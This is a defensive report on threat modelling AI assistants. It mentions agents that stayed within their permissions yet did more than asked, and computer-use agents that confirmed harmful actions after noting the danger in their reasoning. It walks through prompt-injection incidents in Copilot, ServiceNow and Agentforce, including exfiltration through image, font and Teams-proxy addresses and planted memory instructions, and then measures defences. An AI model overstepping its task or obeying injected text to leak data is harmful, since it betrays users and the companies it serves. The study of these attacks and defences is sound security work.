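EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) let an outsider steal company data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee a single email. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft finished fixing the vulnerability in May, and the public learned of the vulnerability in June. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account.

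The attacker has no access to Copilot and only needs an employee who uses it. The data then flows as follows.

1. The email arrives in the employee's mailbox. It contains no malware, and its instructions read like a request to the recipient.
2. Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection doesn't recognise the email as an attack, partly because it never mentions AI.
3. The employee asks Copilot a question, and retrieval returns the email together with company data. The researchers made this more likely by writing a long email with sections on many everyday workplace subjects.
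4. The model follows the email's instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in its prompt and writes it into a web address in the answer.
5. A filter removes outside links from the answer, but it misses a less common way of writing them.
6. The address is that of an image, so the employee's browser tries to load it as soon as the answer appears.
7. The browser accepts images only from approved sites. One of these is a Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside content on request, so the researchers route the address through it, and Teams passes the data to the attacker's server.

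The employee doesn't have to click on anything. The email also includes a request that the reader never mention it, so Copilot's answer doesn't show where the attack came from. Everything in the model's prompt is exposed, including the chat history and any files or messages Copilot has retrieved.

| Step | MAESTRO layer | Trust boundary crossed | Who could fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Email arrives | 2 | From an outside sender into the company's mailbox | The customer's mail filter, in principle, but the email looks ordinary |
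| 2. Classifier misses it | 6 | From unchecked to supposedly checked text | Microsoft |
| 3. Retrieval returns it | 2, 3 | From outside text into a prompt with internal data | Microsoft; the customer can limit what each employee may read |
| 4. Model obeys | 1 | None that the model enforces | Nobody completely |
| 5. Link filter misses the address | 6 | From the model's output into the chat pane | Microsoft |
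| 6. Browser requests the image | 7 | From the chat pane to the network | Microsoft |
| 7. Teams forwards the request | 4 | From Microsoft's service to the attacker's server | Microsoft |

Almost all the repairs had to come from Microsoft. Ravia knows of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack. A customer with tight file permissions would have lost less, because Copilot can only leak what the employee is allowed to read.

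Microsoft and NIST disagreed in their official ratings on whether EchoLeak crossed a security boundary. In version 3.1 of CVSS, analysts record whether an attack on one component harms something outside that component's authority. Microsoft decided that EchoLeak did and scored the flaw 9.3, while NIST's analysts decided that it didn't and scored it 7.5, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Microsoft also recorded a slight loss of integrity, but the disagreement over the boundary accounts for 1.1 points of the 1.8-point difference.

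Microsoft had evidently thought of the general threats, since it had safeguards against injected instructions, outside links and images from unknown sites. A layered threat model with entries for "prompt injection" and "data leakage" would have added nothing, and a team might have marked both as dealt with. To be useful, the model would have had to list every form of output that makes a browser contact another server and every approved service that will forward a request. A team would find these mostly by checking the controls, which is part of answering Shostack's question "Did we do a good job?"

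The Teams service is the best argument here for reviewing the layers together. Reviewers looking only at Copilot could reasonably trust another Microsoft product, and those looking at Teams had little reason to think about text written by a language model.

### A new feature opens another way out

Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's account of CVE-2026-24299, describes a similar theft through a feature that displays web pages inside Copilot's chat. The researcher first noticed the feature in September or October 2025, a few months after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak.

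In the demonstration, a user opens a shared Word document that contains hidden instructions and types a greeting to Copilot. The model searches the mailbox for a particular email, then writes a small web page and puts the email's text into the address of a font the page uses. When the browser requests the font, the attacker's server receives the text.

Microsoft had again blocked the familiar route. The feature removed images and showed the page's code by default instead of the page itself. But its rules for fonts were looser than those for images, and the hidden instructions could direct Copilot to open the preview. The list of approved sites also varied with the program in which Copilot was running, so a test in one program proved little about another. A threat model that showed "the chat pane" as one box in layer 7 would have hidden these differences.

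The same researcher found that a document could make Copilot write to its long-term memory. In one demonstration, the user asks for a summary of an Albert Einstein biography and answers "yes" or "no" when Copilot asks whether the summary was helpful. Either reply makes Copilot store an instruction to leak any password the user pastes into later conversations. The memory was on by default, and according to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, changes to it left no entries in the audit log. Apart from a small "Memory updated" notice, the user had little reason to suspect anything.

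To anticipate these attacks, a team would have had to reopen its threat model when Microsoft added each feature. The MAESTRO playbook requires this for new tools, which should cover the memory feature. The web page display is easier to overlook because it gives the assistant no new permissions and seems to affect only presentation.

### An ordinary login fault behind AI agents

ServiceNow sells software for IT support and other internal services. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni found a flaw in that software, CVE-2025-12420, which an attacker could exploit without deceiving a language model. He called it BodySnatcher.

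ServiceNow lets outside programs, such as Slack, pass messages to its chatbot. As AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability* explains, each program identifies itself with a secret, and ServiceNow then looks up the account of the person sending the message. The connections ServiceNow added for AI agents used the same secret in every customer's installation and matched people to accounts by email address alone. Anyone who knew the secret and an employee's email address could pose as that employee, even if the employee was an administrator.

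This would have been a modest problem with the older chatbot, which followed fixed procedures. An impostor could do little more than send support staff a misleading message without seeing the reply. The AI agents made the problem much worse. An internal function could start any active agent, even one the customer had never made available in a chat, and ServiceNow had supplied an example agent that could create records in any table. Costello used this agent to create an administrator account for himself.

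The agent asked for confirmation before each change. Costello couldn't see the request, but he sent an approval anyway, and ServiceNow accepted it because it appeared to come from the administrator. In the accounts-payable example, the person confirming was at least a real clerk. A threat model that records "a human confirms" should also record how the software verifies who is confirming.

STRIDE's first category, spoofing, covers the login fault, so an analyst wouldn't have needed a list of AI threats to find it. MAESTRO would have been more useful for judging how serious the fault was, since a weak identity check in layer 6 became critical only when combined with a powerful agent in layer 7. But customers couldn't inspect the internal function in ServiceNow's design tool, so only ServiceNow could realistically have done this analysis.

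Copilot has also had conventional faults. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-41106* (2026) records one that could redirect a user from a trusted address to an untrusted site. The fault scored 9.3, the same as Microsoft's rating for EchoLeak.

### A public form and a third-party connection

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building AI agents that work with customer records. Companies can connect it to a web form where visitors, such as conference attendees, leave their details for sales staff. Noma Security found that an outsider could put instructions in this form, a flaw it named ForcedLeak. When an employee later asked Agentforce about the entry, the agent carried out the hidden instructions along with the employee's request. It collected information about other potential customers and sent it out in a request for an image (The Hacker News, 2025).

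The form's contents end up in the company's own CRM system, where they can pass for internal data. Data could then leave by a less common route. Salesforce's list of approved sites included a domain whose registration had expired, so an attacker could take it over. This control could fail without any change to the software. A useful threat model would have treated "we control every approved site" as an assumption that somebody must recheck.

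Salesforce had been strengthening Agentforce against prompt injection in the summer of 2025. Its *Security Advisories* for August require a person to confirm actions such as cancelling an order or resetting a password. The ten actions listed all change something. ForcedLeak only needed Agentforce to read records and produce an answer, so requiring confirmation for those actions wouldn't have stopped it.

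A real intrusion also occurred in August. Someone compromised the connection between Drift, a sales chat application from Salesloft, and its customers' Salesforce data, and may have gained access to that data, according to Salesforce (2025). Salesforce said that its own core platform had no vulnerability. The weak point was a connector that belonged to neither the customers nor Salesforce.

| Incident | Entry point | Layers crossed | Harm | Repair |
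|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email from outside | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | Demonstrated theft of company data | Microsoft, about four months after the report |
| CVE-2026-24299 | Shared document | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 | Demonstrated theft of emails and, through the memory, of later passwords | Microsoft, 140 days after the first report |
| BodySnatcher | Chatbot's programming interface | 3, 6, 7 | Demonstrated creation of an administrator account | ServiceNow, within 7 days; some customers had to install updates |
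| ForcedLeak | Public web form | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | Demonstrated theft of CRM data | Salesforce, after 42 days; customers maintain a list of trusted sites |
| Drift | Third-party application's connection | 2, 7 | Possible access to real customers' data | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the access tokens; Salesforce cut the connection |

### What the customer had to do afterwards

Both Copilot flaws were in a service that only Microsoft runs, so customers had no patches to install. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports Microsoft's statement that EchoLeak required no action from them. This is convenient, but customers were also exposed for months to flaws they didn't know about and couldn't repair.

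The official records don't help security teams much either. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24299* describes a command injection in Copilot that lets an attacker disclose information over a network, and the EchoLeak record is worded almost identically. Neither description shows that one attack sent data out through an image and a Teams service and the other through a font, so a security team has to read the researchers' reports to update its threat model. GCVE's record of EchoLeak also included an automated estimate, dated November 2026, of a 7% chance of exploitation within 30 days, although Microsoft had fixed the only running copy of the service 18 months earlier.

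Customers may still have work to do after the vendor has completely fixed a flaw. A false memory in Copilot affects the user's conversations until somebody deletes it, and a hostile entry stays in a CRM system after the vendor has blocked the route for sending data out. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, reports Noma's advice to search existing sales entries for suspicious text.

ServiceNow updated the systems it hosts in October 2025, changed the shared secret and removed the example agent. AppOmni says that cloud customers needed to do nothing more, but the vulnerability record (GCVE, 2026) mentions separate updates for hosted customers with unusual configurations and for those who run the software themselves. A customer that relied on AppOmni's summary might therefore have missed an update it needed. Customers may also have built their own connections with the same weakness.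 AppOmni advises them to require a second login factor, review new agents before use and switch off agents that nobody needs.

Salesforce recovered the expired domain and, from September 8, 2025, stopped its agents from sending output to sites that aren't on a trusted list. Each customer's administrators have to add the sites their agents need, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. Salesforce therefore enforces the list, but the customer shares responsibility for its contents. An administrator who approves a site too readily, or forgets to remove one that later changes hands, could let agents leak data again.

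### The problem of hindsight

An incident is easy to assign to layers once somebody has explained it. The tables above place EchoLeak in six of MAESTRO's seven layers. It could easily be placed in the remaining one, layer 5, too, because hiding the email's role from the user is arguably a failure of observability. The layers are meant to cover the whole system, so almost any incident will fit somewhere, and a fit is no evidence that the layers would have helped anyone find the flaw.

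Other classifications are just as flexible. OWASP's list, for example, has been applied to EchoLeak in two defensible ways. Ravia places the attack in three categories and considers prompt injection the best match. In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public information, Reddy and Gujral (2025) divide the attack into six steps and assign them to five categories of an older edition of the list.

A threat model predicts an incident only if it predates the incident and names the way in, the way out and the path between them. For EchoLeak, an adequate entry might have read, "An outside email can make the chat pane send company data to any website through a Teams service that we trust." An entry for "data leakage" would be too broad because it would match four of the five incidents in the table.

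Aim Labs built the EchoLeak attack a month before Huang published the MAESTRO framework, so no MAESTRO model can predate the attack's discovery. Huang's general threat lists do predate its public disclosure, so they allow a limited test. They include compromised retrieval and data leakage between layers, which describe parts of the attack, but none of the fifty threats describes an answer that causes the user's browser to send data out. Embrace The Red's author had already reported the same kind of leak through images in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023, and Microsoft had fixed it.

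CVE-2026-24299 allows a better test because Reddy and Gujral published their study in September 2025, before Microsoft received the first report of the flaw on October 16. Their analysis starts from the attacker's goal and access, the victim's situation and the existing safeguards, and then follows the data, rather than dividing the system into layers as MAESTRO does.

Reddy and Gujral anticipated much of the later attack, though they missed the memory entirely. They considered hostile documents as well as emails, and advised vendors to treat every new feature as new attack surface. They also recommended limiting any web page written by the model to links, emphasis and plain images, which would have ruled out the style sheets that loaded the font. They listed images, other media and network connections as ways data could leave, but not fonts, although their general advice to block everything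 by default would have covered those too.

This result is respectable but limited, because the second attack closely resembled the one already studied, and there were so many recommendations that some were bound to match. It does suggest that following data all the way to the browser helps predict new attacks, whether or not the threat model uses layers.

A company could run such a test on its own threat model with little effort. The company would save a dated copy of the model and wait for researchers to publish a flaw in a product it uses. Somebody who hadn't written the model would check whether it included the attack's entry, exit and path. After several flaws, the company would have a record of what its model had covered, which nobody could have adjusted to fit the flaws.

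### Why published flaws are a biased sample

Companies that sell protection for AI systems or business software found three of the five cases. Aim Labs developed safeguards based on its EchoLeak research, and AppOmni's report ends by advertising a product for ServiceNow. Noma had recently raised $100 million for its AI agent security platform, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. The flaws were real, and the vendors repaired them. But the security companies have more commercial reason to look for and publish dramatic attacks involving AI than routine permissions errors.

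Researchers also concentrate on popular products they can obtain and test, so an assistant that a manufacturer builds for its own staff will rarely appear in a public report, however insecure it is. Failures that involve no attacker, such as misread digits and invented expense rules, are also missing because they seldom lead to a vulnerability record.

Counting the published flaws is no more reliable. One researcher's five separate reports ended up under a single number, CVE-2026-24299. Salesforce's public list of advisories had no entry for ForcedLeak as of early October 2025. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, classes flaws in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce as an incident with actual harm because data left the systems, but it doesn't identify who took the data. If a researcher's demonstration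 counts as actual harm, EchoLeak would also qualify, even though its official record lists no exploitation.

Selecting only the flaws rated most severe would also distort the check. Microsoft rated CVE-2026-24299 as medium, although demonstrations showed that it could be used to steal much the same data as EchoLeak. A lack of known victims also doesn't prove that nobody used a flaw, especially when the attack hides its source or changes a memory that isn't logged.

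These cases can therefore show gaps in a particular threat model, but not what share of all threats it would catch. They are also a poor guide to priorities, because four of the five involve the theft or possible theft of data and none involves a false change to a supplier's bank account, the most serious risk for the accounts-payable assistant.

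## Choosing controls and measuring what they reduce

A team can waste effort by choosing one control for each threat on its ranked list, or at least one for each layer. The false invoice in the accounts-payable example passes through several layers, but blocking it at one point is enough to stop it, and further controls on the same path may add little. When an attacker has several routes to the same goal, however, closing only one achieves almost nothing, because the attacker can take another.

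Moia and colleagues match defences to threats and to phases of development, which helps a team find candidate controls. To choose among them, the team also needs to know how the steps of an attack combine, which an attack-defence tree shows. The attacker's goal is at the top, the steps that lead to it branch out below, and each control sits beside the step it interrupts. Neha Nagaraja and Hayretdin Bahsi of Northern Arizona University developed such trees over three studies of a healthcare assistant.

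### From a STRIDE analysis to attack trees

The assistant answers questions from patients and clinicians. It has a web application, a platform that holds patient records, an orchestrator, a language model, and outside services such as a translator and a medical knowledge base. An enterprise assistant has much the same parts, with business records in place of medical ones.

In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (2025), Nagaraja and Bahsi drew a data flow diagram with 5 outside parties, 7 processes, 4 data stores, 33 data flows and 8 trust boundaries. They applied STRIDE to each element, using attacks from ATLAS, OWASP's list and ordinary cybersecurity. They found prompt injection both in the flow from the user to the web application and in the language model itself. A security team could filter the flow, and data scientists could train the model to resist injected instructions.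 Because these teams often work separately, as Nagaraja and Bahsi point out, nobody may ask whether the company needs both measures.

The study assumes that the model's answers are trustworthy, which leaves out accidents such as an invented dosage.

A follow-up by Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, grouped the threats by the attacker's goal, which could be interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records or blocking access to them. For the first goal, they scored four risks by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness scored 20, corrupted medication advice 16, unauthorised procedures 12, and mixing up patients' data 9. Each likelihood depends mainly on the most feasible route to that harm, which was prompt injection for the top two risks.

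The trees also showed that indirect prompt injection and poisoning of the knowledge base both depend on the system accepting unchecked text from outside, so one control at that point could hinder both.

### How to score a path

To compare sets of controls, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, added scores from version 3.1 of CVSS, the standard severity score. They matched each attack step to a published vulnerability of a similar kind and borrowed its exploitability, which measures how easy an attack is:

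exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

CVSS assigns a number to each rating. An attack that works over a network, is simple, and needs no privileges or help from a user scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, the maximum. If the attack is complex, 0.44 replaces 0.77 and the result is 2.22.

Four rules combine the steps:

- If any one of several steps is enough, the highest exploitability counts, because the attacker picks the easiest.
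- If the attacker needs all of them, the lowest counts.
- If the attacker must gain a foothold and then carry out the attack, the lower of the two stages counts.
- The attack takes its complexity from the majority of the possible footholds, and a tie counts as high.

The analyst adds impact only once, at the goal. A high impact on one property, such as confidentiality, adds 3.60, and CVSS rounds the total up to one decimal place.

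A small tree, simplified from the study, shows how this works. An attacker wants to leak patient records by prompt injection and needs a way to put text into the prompt. They can be a malicious user (exploitability 2.84, low complexity) or intercept a user's connection (exploitability 2.22, high complexity). The two routes split evenly between low and high complexity, so the injection counts as complex.

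| Controls | Malicious user | Interception | Best foothold | Injection | Whole path | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.84 | 2.22 | 2.84 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Tighter user roles | 1.23 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Tighter user roles and stricter certificate checks | 1.23 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 |

Tighter roles make an attack much harder for a malicious user, but the score for the path falls only when the company also makes interception harder.

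The same tree shows a flaw in the majority rule. Without interception, the only foothold would be simple, the injection would score 3.89, and the path would score 2.84, for a final score of 6.5. Giving the attacker an extra route therefore lowers the score from 6.5 to 5.9, although it would not leave a real attacker worse off. A team using this method could avoid the problem by scoring each route from start to finish and taking the highest result.

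### Scores before and after the controls

Nagaraja and Bahsi applied sets of controls to two of the paths an attacker could use to interfere with medical procedures. They gave each control a cost level, from 1 for a minor change of settings to 4 for an organisation-wide programme or continuing work by staff.

| Controls | Prompt injection: exploitability | Final score | Cost | Orchestration errors: exploitability | Final score | Cost |
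|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 | – | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Main footholds only | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 2–4 |
| All footholds | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 3–4 |
| The attack step only | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |
| All footholds and the attack step | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 3–4 |

For prompt injection, the controls on footholds include stronger logins, device checks, narrower roles and limited access keys. The controls on the attack step clean up the text and separate instructions from data. The last row also requires a person to approve high-impact actions. Approval has the highest cost level but adds no reduction once the company has hardened every foothold. Nagaraja and Bahsi call this "double-paying", though they still consider approval useful as a fail-safe.

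This result doesn't apply to an assistant that reads email. All five footholds in the study are ways to misuse or take over a user's access to the assistant, but a stranger who sends an email needs none of them. If the tree had a sixth foothold, "send a document", with the maximum exploitability of 3.89, hardening the other five would leave the path at 2.22. Human approval would no longer be redundant, because it would reduce the path to 1.62.

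Nagaraja and Bahsi find more broadly that many different threats share a few dominant paths and weak points. Prompt injection appears in the trees for all three goals. All seven ways of blocking access to records start from the same five weaknesses, including poor authentication and missing limits on requests. This is a good reason to look for shared weak points before buying a control for each threat. However, the pattern arises partly because the researchers reused branches and published vulnerabilities from one goal's tree to the next.

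The scores are less useful for deciding which path to tackle first. Before any controls, 13 of the 15 paths score exactly 7.5.

All these reductions are modelled, and nobody tested them by attacking the assistant with and without the controls. Stronger logins cut the exploitability of a hijacked account from 2.84 to 1.23 only because the researchers changed "privileges required" from low to high. The scores also don't separate weak guardrails from strong ones, because CVSS has just two levels of attack complexity. Delimiters around outside text, at cost level 1, therefore lower the score as much as several guardrails together.

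Because the method keeps impact fixed, it gives no credit for limiting damage. It also gives no credit for logging, which doesn't make attacks harder.

### MATRA starts from business impact

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, May 2026) works from the harm a company wants to avoid. It describes the system, draws a data flow diagram, and then asks the owners how badly the business would suffer if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. It builds attack trees for the serious cases and rates the risk from 1 to 9. The steps combine much as they do in the healthcare study.

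The paper studies OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, edit files, browse the web and send messages. In its hypothetical example, a developer who runs a small online booking business lets OpenClaw answer customers' emails and query the live database. The analysis produced nine harmful scenarios, eight with high impact, and the paper assesses how controls affect three of them.

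| Harm | Cause | Risk before | Controls | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer data | A customer's email with hidden instructions | 9 | Closed container without network access | 9 |
| Theft of customer data | The same | 9 | The container, a list of permitted email recipients, and removal of links that carry data | 3 |
| Overloaded booking platform | Hidden instructions on a web page | 9 | Limits on database queries | 3 |
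| Corrupted booking records | A mistake by the model | 6 | Read-only access to the database | 3 |

The container is a sensible control for MAESTRO's infrastructure layer, yet it doesn't reduce any of these risks on its own. It stops commands from contacting the internet, but OpenClaw's messaging function runs outside it. An injected instruction can still make the assistant send the data by email, or put it in the address of an image that the chat program loads automatically, much as in EchoLeak. The container doesn't protect the database either, because the assistant needs access to it.

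None of the controls makes injection less likely, because the assistant's work includes reading customers' emails. Van hamme and colleagues conclude that limiting what injected instructions can achieve works better than relying mainly on detecting them.

The database example also shows that a control can block useful work, which MATRA doesn't score. The developer asks OpenClaw to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the model writes a command that cancels the paid ones too. Read-only access would prevent the mistake, but also the cancellations the developer wanted. The paper's other suggestion, showing the developer the changes before the database saves them, fits that request better.

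The ratings are again expert judgements. For the database mistake, MATRA uses the high impact rating of a deliberate attack, although its table rates accidental corruption as moderate. With the moderate rating, the risk would fall from 4 to 2 instead of from 6 to 3.

### Five controls for an embedded assistant

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide measurements for several of the main controls.

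| Control | MAESTRO layer | What enforces it | Main cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | 6, and 2 for retrieval | Software outside the model | Some legitimate requests fail |
| Separation of untrusted content from commands | 1 and 3 | The model, or detectors around it | False alarms and slower answers |
| Limits on outgoing links and data | 6 and 7 | Software outside the model | Missing images, blocked messages |
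| Confirmation of consequential actions | 6 and 7 | A person, with software that waits for the answer | Time and attention |
| Logging | 5 | Software outside the model | Little time, but more records of private conversations |

#### Narrower permissions

Permissions work best when they control what data reaches the model. *AgentSecBench* (2026) tested whether an assistant that serves several organisations would reveal one organisation's data to another. When software filtered out the other organisations' data before it reached the model, the measured leak disappeared, because a model can't reveal text it never received. A much larger leak remained when delimiters only labelled the data.

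Limits on what an agent may do have had less encouraging results. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy of minimal access. Usefulness fell by 64–75% on three of the four models for which it was recorded, with no measurable gain in security. The test may understate how well permissions work, because it seems to involve agents that run commands, where one permission can cover many actions. A connector with a few narrow functions, such as "create ticket", should be easier to restrict without making it useless.

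Even well-chosen permissions don't prevent every unwanted action. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners reported that agents had stayed within their permissions and still done more than anyone asked. Many permitted actions can also add up to a harmful one, as with the salesperson who extracts thousands of customer records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and concludes that the two main unsolved problems are limiting this accumulation and reliably checking each action when the agent calls a tool.

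#### Separating untrusted content from commands

The largest test of these defences was a public contest run by Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (*LLMail-Inject*, 2025). The 839 participants sent emails intended to make a simulated email assistant send a message without its user's permission. They made 461,640 attempts, knowing in general terms which defences they faced.

In the most complex of the four scenarios, teams also had to use the email to obtain a confidential figure from another message. The table gives the share of teams that succeeded when the assistant used GPT-4o-mini. The other columns cover several scenarios from the main phase.

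| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average attempts before a team's first success | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that looks for suspicious text | 60% | 89 | 60–68% |
| Marking outside text and telling the model not to obey it | 53% | – | – |
| Detector that reads the model's internal activity | 44% | 159 | 76–95% |
| Another language model that judges each email | 32% | 506 | 99.4% |
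| All of them together | 17% | – | 99.8% without the marking |

The judge caught 99.4% of the attacks that had made the assistant call its email function, yet about a third of the teams eventually got past it. The teams could keep trying, and they received feedback on each attempt, which a real attacker usually wouldn't get. The detection rate per attempt is therefore a poor predictor of whether a determined attacker will succeed. It does affect how much work the attacker must do and how many chances the company has to notice the attack.

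Combining detectors helps less than their separate results suggest. The judge missed 0.6% of the attacks and the older classifier missed about 40%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would miss about 0.24%, but they missed 0.4%, so an email that gets past one detector is more likely to get past the other. The contest still supports using several defences. In a second phase with stronger versions of the defences, no participant beat the full set on GPT-4o-mini, although this phase left out the scenario with the confidential figure and changed several defences at once.

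False alarms inconvenience users. Abdelnabi and colleagues set the detectors to flag fewer than 5% of harmless texts in the calibration data. At a rate just below that, an employee who receives 100 emails a day would still have several blocked.

Newer models resist injection better, but not reliably. Attacks replayed from the contest succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o and 23% against GPT-5. Of 500 new attacks written by a language model, 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. A version of Meta's Llama trained to resist injection still failed 32% of the time, compared with less than 5% on earlier benchmarks. *INFUSE* nevertheless found that, of its three added defences, only this kind of training measurably improved security.

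#### Limits on outgoing links and data

A list of permitted recipients or websites stops data from leaving by the routes it covers, but it can't stop confidential data from going to a permitted recipient. The evidence for such lists comes mainly from MATRA's expert ratings and the fixes vendors made after incidents.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem. In its example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the raw rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so a check of the send request alone finds nothing wrong.

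One monitor records every operation and tracks which data went into each file, without relying on the agent's own description. Before a file is sent, the monitor compares this history with the user's instructions. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations and missed 13. When it also blocked actions that broke the rules or that it couldn't assess, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, but the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

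This is one of the strongest results for a control outside the model, but the researchers designed both the monitor and the test. The monitor also works only when a request includes an instruction it can enforce, such as "totals only", and many office requests don't.

#### Confirmation of consequential actions

Hossain and colleagues also tested how much protection a confirmation gives. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them harmful, using one of four displays.

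| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, with the overall effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

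An ordinary approval prompt stopped fewer than half of the harmful requests. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the overall effect seems to help further, but the estimated benefit over the log, 7.9 percentage points, is uncertain (95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase).

In a real office, harmful requests are much rarer than in the study. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and people behave as they did in the experiment. Over about 3,200 requests, the best display would prevent one more harmful approval than the short description, but people would also refuse about 190 more legitimate requests and spend 15 more hours reading. That could be worthwhile for changes to suppliers' bank accounts, but not for every calendar entry. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a suitable arrangement,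 in which software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and asks a person about the rest. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them.

Frequent prompts also make people careless. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. Most prompts in current products show only a raw command on one line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

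The text in the approval prompt needs to come from a source other than the agent. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated an approver who believes the agent's explanation. Adding an accurate summary of the action did not protect this approver while the explanation remained on the screen. The accounts-payable clerk had the same problem with the agent's explanation, "routine update of supplier details".

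#### Logging

Logging earns no credit in the healthcare study's scores, but a log can help people notice an attack sooner, and the company needs it to undo the damage. Surapani and colleagues argue that a company should be able to trace every consequential action to the person who authorised it, and that this person should be able to contest the action afterwards. They found few documented systems that do this reliably from start to finish.

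A log can also help prevent harm if a person or program uses it before the action takes place. Hossain and colleagues' monitor depends on a trusted record of events. Volunteers in their study approved fewer harmful requests when they saw the log and the user's instructions, although it didn't separate the effects of the two. Software outside the model has to write the log, because a model under an attacker's influence may misreport its actions.

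### Controls that depend on the model

Delimiters, standing instructions, special training and asking the model to check its own actions all work by changing how the model is likely to behave. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. When asked directly, models using step-by-step reasoning said that 90–97% of the harmful tasks should stop, compared with 9–15% of nearly identical harmless ones. While carrying out the tasks, the agents often confirmed the harmful action anyway, sometimes after noting the danger in their reasoning. A model's ability to recognise a harm is therefore weak evidence that it will avoid causing it.

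Software outside the model applies its rules regardless of what the model writes, but the rules can still be wrong or incomplete. *INFUSE* also tested a gate that takes its rules only from the user's original request, so that injected text can't change them. The gate had almost no effect on how often attacks succeeded, which shows that moving a control outside the model isn't enough if the rules still permit the harmful action. The result isn't evidence against CaMeL, the more thorough design on which the gate was based, because the gate was a simplified version that checked only commands.

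For each serious path, a company could first look for a rule outside the model that blocks the final harm, such as the ERP system's requirement for a second approval, and then use detectors and better-trained models to reduce how many attempts get that far. To decide whether to keep a control, the company could run the same attacks and legitimate tasks with and without it. It should record how many attacks succeed, how much useful work the assistant completes and how much time people spend on approvals. Some of these tests should remove one control at a time from the full set, since a control that works well alone may add nothing to the others.
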